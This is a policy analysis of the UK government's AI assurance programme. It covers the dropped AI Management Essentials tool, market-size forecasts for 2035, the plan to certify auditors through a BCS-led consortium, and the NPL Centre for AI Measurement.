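On 3 November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had "published the AI management essentials" and was updating them to meet industry's needs, according to Westminster Brief's *AI workforce training*. At that time the government had published only the consultation draft of AI Management Essentials (AIME). On 6 February 2026, a year after the consultation closed, DSIT released its *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) and announced that it would not publish AIME. The cover of the PDF version of the response is dated December 2025.

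The decision also ended the procurement plan. DSIT noted that it could not require a tool it was not going to publish, but it did not reject the plan on its merits. In place of the tool, it intended to develop narrower guidance on basic governance for SMEs that deploy AI. Meanwhile, it pointed to existing support such as BridgeAI, through which the public agency Innovate UK gives smaller firms funding and advice.

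DSIT said it withdrew AIME because the tool was too broad and treated all organisations alike, whatever their size or role. The furniture shop's experience supports this criticism. But it was a reason to revise the tool, and respondents had told DSIT how. Separate routes for buyers and builders would have removed many of the questions the shop could not answer, and the planned decision tree was well suited to providing those routes. The plan also already included the recommendations that respondents found lacking. DSIT did not explain why it preferred to start again.

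DSIT could have given reasons for abandoning the tool. ICAEW's small firms doubted that it was worth their time, and ICAEW cited a government survey in which only about a tenth of organisations had heard of Cyber Essentials after ten years. A voluntary questionnaire without a certificate might have been even less well known. The RTA had also closed a week before the consultation did, so the team that designed AIME was no longer together to revise it. DSIT did not cite the closure, and nothing published shows that it was a factor.

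In its response, DSIT agreed that case studies would make such questions easier to understand and said it would consider including some in future guidance. Oddly, it did not mention that it already ran a catalogue of more than 70. The AIME draft did not refer readers to the Portfolio either, though it referred them to the Introduction several times. If the shop had reached question 7.3 of AIME, it would have learned that it should ask about bias audits, but not where to read about one.

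The replacement guidance does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. *AI Essentials* (August 2026), a survey by the cyber security company CyberSmart of the help available to small firms, mentions the plan but no resulting guidance. CyberSmart went on to propose a free government toolkit of simple first steps, similar to what DSIT had planned.

Small firms still want such help. In July 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses reported that 92% of small firms had concerns about AI, and 31% said that support to use it legally, ethically and responsibly would encourage them to adopt technology. The federation called for a government-backed "Responsible AI Essentials" certificate, according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government’s AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*. On 1 December BIST, the new business department, announced discounts and free training on digital and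 AI tools from 17 technology and finance firms, in Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026). The offer may help businesses like the furniture shop buy more AI tools, but it is not the promised guidance on governing them.

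## The 2024 market report and the programme that followed

AIME was one part of a larger plan to build an AI assurance industry. DSIT set out the plan in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published on 6 November 2024, the same day as the AIME draft. In the report, DSIT measured the British market for AI assurance for the first time, forecast its growth and promised four actions to support it.

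### The market in 2024

DSIT paid for three sets of research. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. DG Cities ran an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders in connected and autonomous vehicles, financial services, and recruitment. Thinks, a research agency, ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

The market figures are slightly older than the report. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier for AI assurance work from November 2023 to March 2024, apparently for this study. An Imperial College London briefing dates the finished study to May 2024, two months before the change of government.

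Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 "in-house adopters". Together they employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys. The count covers only commercial suppliers, so it leaves out universities and charities. Developers were the largest group, so it matters how Frontier separated their assurance work from the rest of their business. DSIT did not explain this in the main text and left the method to an annex, which is listed on the report's landing page.

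The total of 524 suppliers overstates the industry's breadth, because specialists and developers employed 96% of the workforce. Diversified firms and in-house adopters made up 41% of the suppliers but employed only 4% of the staff. The 84 specialists contributed £0.36 billion of the GVA. DSIT pointed out that an earlier government study had found only 17 specialists in 2023, but some of the increase may come from a different way of counting.

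DG Cities asked business leaders which techniques they knew. Almost all were familiar with risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Far fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessments (61%). The least familiar techniques were model cards (37%), short documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs, and red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

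The best-known techniques all existed long before modern AI, so a manager could know risk assessment well without ever having applied it to an algorithm. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. A catalogue of examples could have helped most with the less familiar techniques, but the Portfolio's technique filter has no option for model cards or red teaming.

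The focus groups mattered more for what DSIT did next. Participants, who did not always want to understand assurance in depth, looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark. They distrusted checks done only by a developer with a profit to make, but developers were the largest group of suppliers in the assurance market.

### Two forecasts for 2035

DSIT forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* gives the same basis for the forecast and adds that many of the current barriers could remain. The £6.53 billion is therefore roughly what to expect without much government help.

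Ministers presented the projected growth more as a result of their policies. In the foreword, Peter Kyle wrote that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken". The government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, advertised six-fold growth alongside new support for businesses.

In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT gave a much higher figure of over £18.8 billion by 2035, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". The condition is about the use of AI in general, presumably because companies with more AI systems will need more of them checked. DSIT still started from £1.01 billion in 2024, and did not show in the roadmap how it had calculated the higher figure.

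Each forecast implies an annual growth rate. If the market grows by a fraction g in each of the eleven years from 2024 to 2035, then 1.01 × (1 + g)^11 = 6.53, so g = (6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1, or about 18.5% a year.

| GVA in 2035 | Assumption | Multiple of 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | Recent growth continues and many barriers remain | 6.5 | 18.5% |
| £18.8 billion | The barriers to wider AI adoption come down | 18.6 | about 30% |

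At the slower rate the market would not reach £18.8 billion until about 2041.

The lower forecast is ambitious but has a precedent. According to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), the GVA of the much larger cyber security sector rose 17% in a year to about £9.1 billion. AI assurance would have to grow slightly faster than that for eleven years running. The higher forecast, £18.8 billion, would make AI assurance twice as large as the cyber security sector is now. It would also be larger than the entire British AI sector was in 2024, which was £11.8 billion according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. The AI sector had roughly doubled in a year, so very fast growth is possible, but the higher forecast is best read as an optimistic scenario.

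Both forecasts remain in use, and people sometimes mix up their conditions. In a June 2026 BCS announcement, the main text gives the £18.8 billion forecast, while techUK's Sue Daley refers to six-fold growth "if market barriers are addressed".

The roadmap also contains two different counts of firms. The foreword has "over 524 companies", but in the introduction DSIT wrote that its 2024 analysis had identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The number 161 does not appear in the main text of the 2024 report, and no combination of Frontier's four categories adds up to it. Most likely, 524 firms sold assurance in the UK and 161 of them were based there. If so, more than two-thirds of the suppliers were foreign. DSIT never explained the difference, but 161 was not a new count, so it does not show that the industry had shrunk.

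### What became of the four promises

The AI Assurance Platform mattered most for the Portfolio. DSIT planned it as a "one-stop-shop" that would house the catalogue, the Introduction to AI assurance and a new AI Essentials toolkit, whose first item was to be AIME. A small firm unsure about bias audits might then have found an explanation and a real example on the same site.

The platform seems to have lapsed. DSIT did not mention it in the roadmap ten months later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the programme without mentioning it. The Portfolio and the Introduction stayed on separate GOV.UK pages.

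There is just as little sign of the terminology tool, which the roadmap also does not mention. It was meant to define the main terms in British and foreign frameworks and show how they relate to each other. DSIT had already started work on it with NIST and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The interviews had shown the need for it, as people in the vehicle industry talked about "trustworthy AI", recruiters about "ethical AI" and financiers about "risk management".

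DSIT also promised that the RTA and the AI Safety Institute would work together on new assurance methods, with extra money for the Institute's grants on systemic safety. The RTA closed less than three months later. In the roadmap, DSIT said the Institute's work focused on the security risks of advanced AI, not on assurance across the whole economy. The Institute was still part of the programme in June 2026, when techUK named it and NPL as anchors of the work on innovation and measurement.

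The fourth promise was a plan for independent assurance, due by the end of 2024. The plan, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, appeared eight months late, on 3 September 2025, and the rest of the programme developed from it.

### Why DSIT chose to certify people

If the supermarket wants an outside auditor for its recruitment software, it may not know which one to trust. In the roadmap, DSIT considered three options that could help. A professional body could certify or register the individual auditor, a certifier could approve the procedure the auditor uses for bias audits, or UKAS, the national accreditation service, could accredit the auditor's firm.

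DSIT thought the market was too young to start approving procedures. Many of the relevant standards were new and few firms had adopted them, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist. Auditors also combine procedures differently for each client, and a fixed certificate would make it harder to change a method as practice improved. DSIT was also worried about cost. It cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval under the scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the expense.

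Accrediting assurance firms raised similar problems. Their services vary so much that DSIT doubted one set of requirements could cover them all, and there were few standards to accredit them against. UKAS had begun a pilot, but only for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

DSIT concluded that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model, with a common standard of competence and recognised specialisms. Work on ethics and skills could also start before people agreed on how to test AI systems. DSIT accepted that a regulated professional body would be premature.

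Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who audit governance need stronger leadership and strategy skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use, and newcomers had no clear way into the work.

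Certifying people makes sense as a first step, although it does not make up for the lack of standards. The supermarket could use a qualification to check that its auditor understands statistics and equality law, but two qualified auditors might still disagree about how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

This was a considerable change from the Portfolio, in which CDEI had presented techniques and left readers to judge them. A professional register would let buyers rely on the auditor's credentials instead, which is closer to the shortcuts the focus groups wanted. DSIT did not mention the Portfolio in the roadmap, although the two could have supported each other. A body deciding what auditors need to know would benefit from a good collection of real audits.

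### The consortium

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap (*UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, Computer Weekly, 9 June 2026). BCS leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, complete the core group, and techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

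The consortium has an initial term of one year and three main tasks from the roadmap:

- Write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance.
- Set out the skills and competencies they need.
- Map the information that different kinds of assurance require.

The third task addresses a common complaint from auditors. The supermarket's auditor might need only a description of how managers oversee the software, or might need the training data and the model itself. Suppliers may refuse to share these to protect trade secrets, or may share too much and weaken their security. With an agreed list, both sides would know what to expect before they sign a contract.

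BCS has since divided the work into five strands, adding one on data standards and international compatibility and another on the long-term growth of the profession. It calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code, and aims to have a registration process by the end of the first year. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditing.

By September the consortium had begun all three of the roadmap's tasks. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a conference on 28 September, describes them as "underway" but reports no finished product. That is reasonable progress for a body less than four months old, though its year ends in summer 2027.

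BCS has an interest in the result, because a new profession could bring it members and registration fees. It also wants professionalisation to extend beyond auditors. At a Scottish software conference in September, its deputy president argued that the whole AI industry needs to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BCS's experience of running professional registers is a good reason to have it in charge, but the consortium should explain any decision that favours its own members' qualifications.

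### The innovation fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap's other main commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, intended to pay for new ways to check highly capable AI systems. According to the OECD, the fund would support research, pilots and prototypes in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. DSIT planned to open the first round to applicants in spring 2026.

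On 29 January 2026 the government announced the Centre for AI Measurement instead of an open round. NPL, which runs the centre, called it "a cornerstone" of the fund and said the centre would deliver the fund's objectives. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded it to NPL without competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative.

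ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of that money, it takes up about 95% of the fund, leaving half a million pounds for everyone else. No official document confirms that it does. In September techUK still wrote of the fund "as it opens for applications", so a separate round may have been on the way. Firms may also receive money through the centre. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event planned for 10 November, advertised details of "future funding and support opportunities".

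There is a good case for spending the money on measurement. If two auditors test the same chatbot and get different error rates, a client needs to know whether the chatbot changed, the tests differed or the gap is due to chance. NPL plans to develop methods for defining what a test measures and quantifying its uncertainty, and to help companies try out new assurance tools. This work addresses the lack of standards, which certifying people does not.

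But the contract's published targets are modest. They include at least three research outputs and three events a year, and three joint research projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet all of these without producing a test that any auditor uses.

The launch programme also gives a clue to where assurance work went after DSIT was abolished. The government's keynote speaker was to be Catherine Page, a deputy director at BIST responsible for AI adoption and the growth of the AI sector. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who had led the RTA's work on assurance, was on the programme too, but as a director at Frontier Economics.

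### Would companies buy assurance without a duty?

The programme adds to the supply of good assurance but doesn't oblige anyone to buy it. In 2024 the government intended to impose binding requirements on developers of the most powerful AI systems, but DSIT expected these to affect only a "handful of companies".

Supporters of a voluntary market think that companies already have enough reasons to seek assurance. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested, in passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, that assurance can protect a company's reputation, win customers' trust and reassure investors that an expensive failure is less likely. techUK reported in 2026 that investors were asking for evidence of assurance, insurers were taking it into account and buyers were starting to write AI governance into contracts. A voluntary system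 can also change quickly as the technology does, whereas a law passed now might require audits before anyone had agreed how to do them.

The evidence on demand is mixed. In March 2025 ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance* raised doubts about what AI systems were being assured against, and noted that a company without assurance could still get insurance. techUK's account is more recent, but techUK represents companies that sell these services and gave no figures. Foreign laws may account for some of the demand. DSIT cited a study for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators. The study suggested that more UK customers were looking to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they sought assurance. The DRCF said providers in the study wanted agreed standards and accreditation against them.

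The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, wanted the government to go further. Its *Assuring growth* (2024) recommends a three-year roadmap to mandatory assurance standards. That delay would partly answer the objection that the standards are not ready, because it would give standards writers a deadline and companies time to prepare. Small firms would still face the cost, so mandatory standards would probably have to begin with uses of AI that can seriously harm people.

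Frontier Economics identified an economic reason why a voluntary market might fall short. Assurance has positive externalities, meaning that some of its benefits go to people who do not pay for it. If an audit of the supermarket's software uncovers bias against women, the women the software would have rejected benefit most. They did not choose the software and may never learn why they missed the shortlist, so they can put little commercial pressure on the supermarket to check it. Professional auditors would check the software better, but the supermarket would still have to decide to hire one.

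Frontier therefore listed incentives for companies to adopt assurance among its five policy areas. The other four were greater awareness, accreditation, research funding and consortiums, and DSIT made at least some attempt at each. The closest DSIT came to an incentive was proposing to require government suppliers to use AIME, but it dropped both the proposal and the tool.
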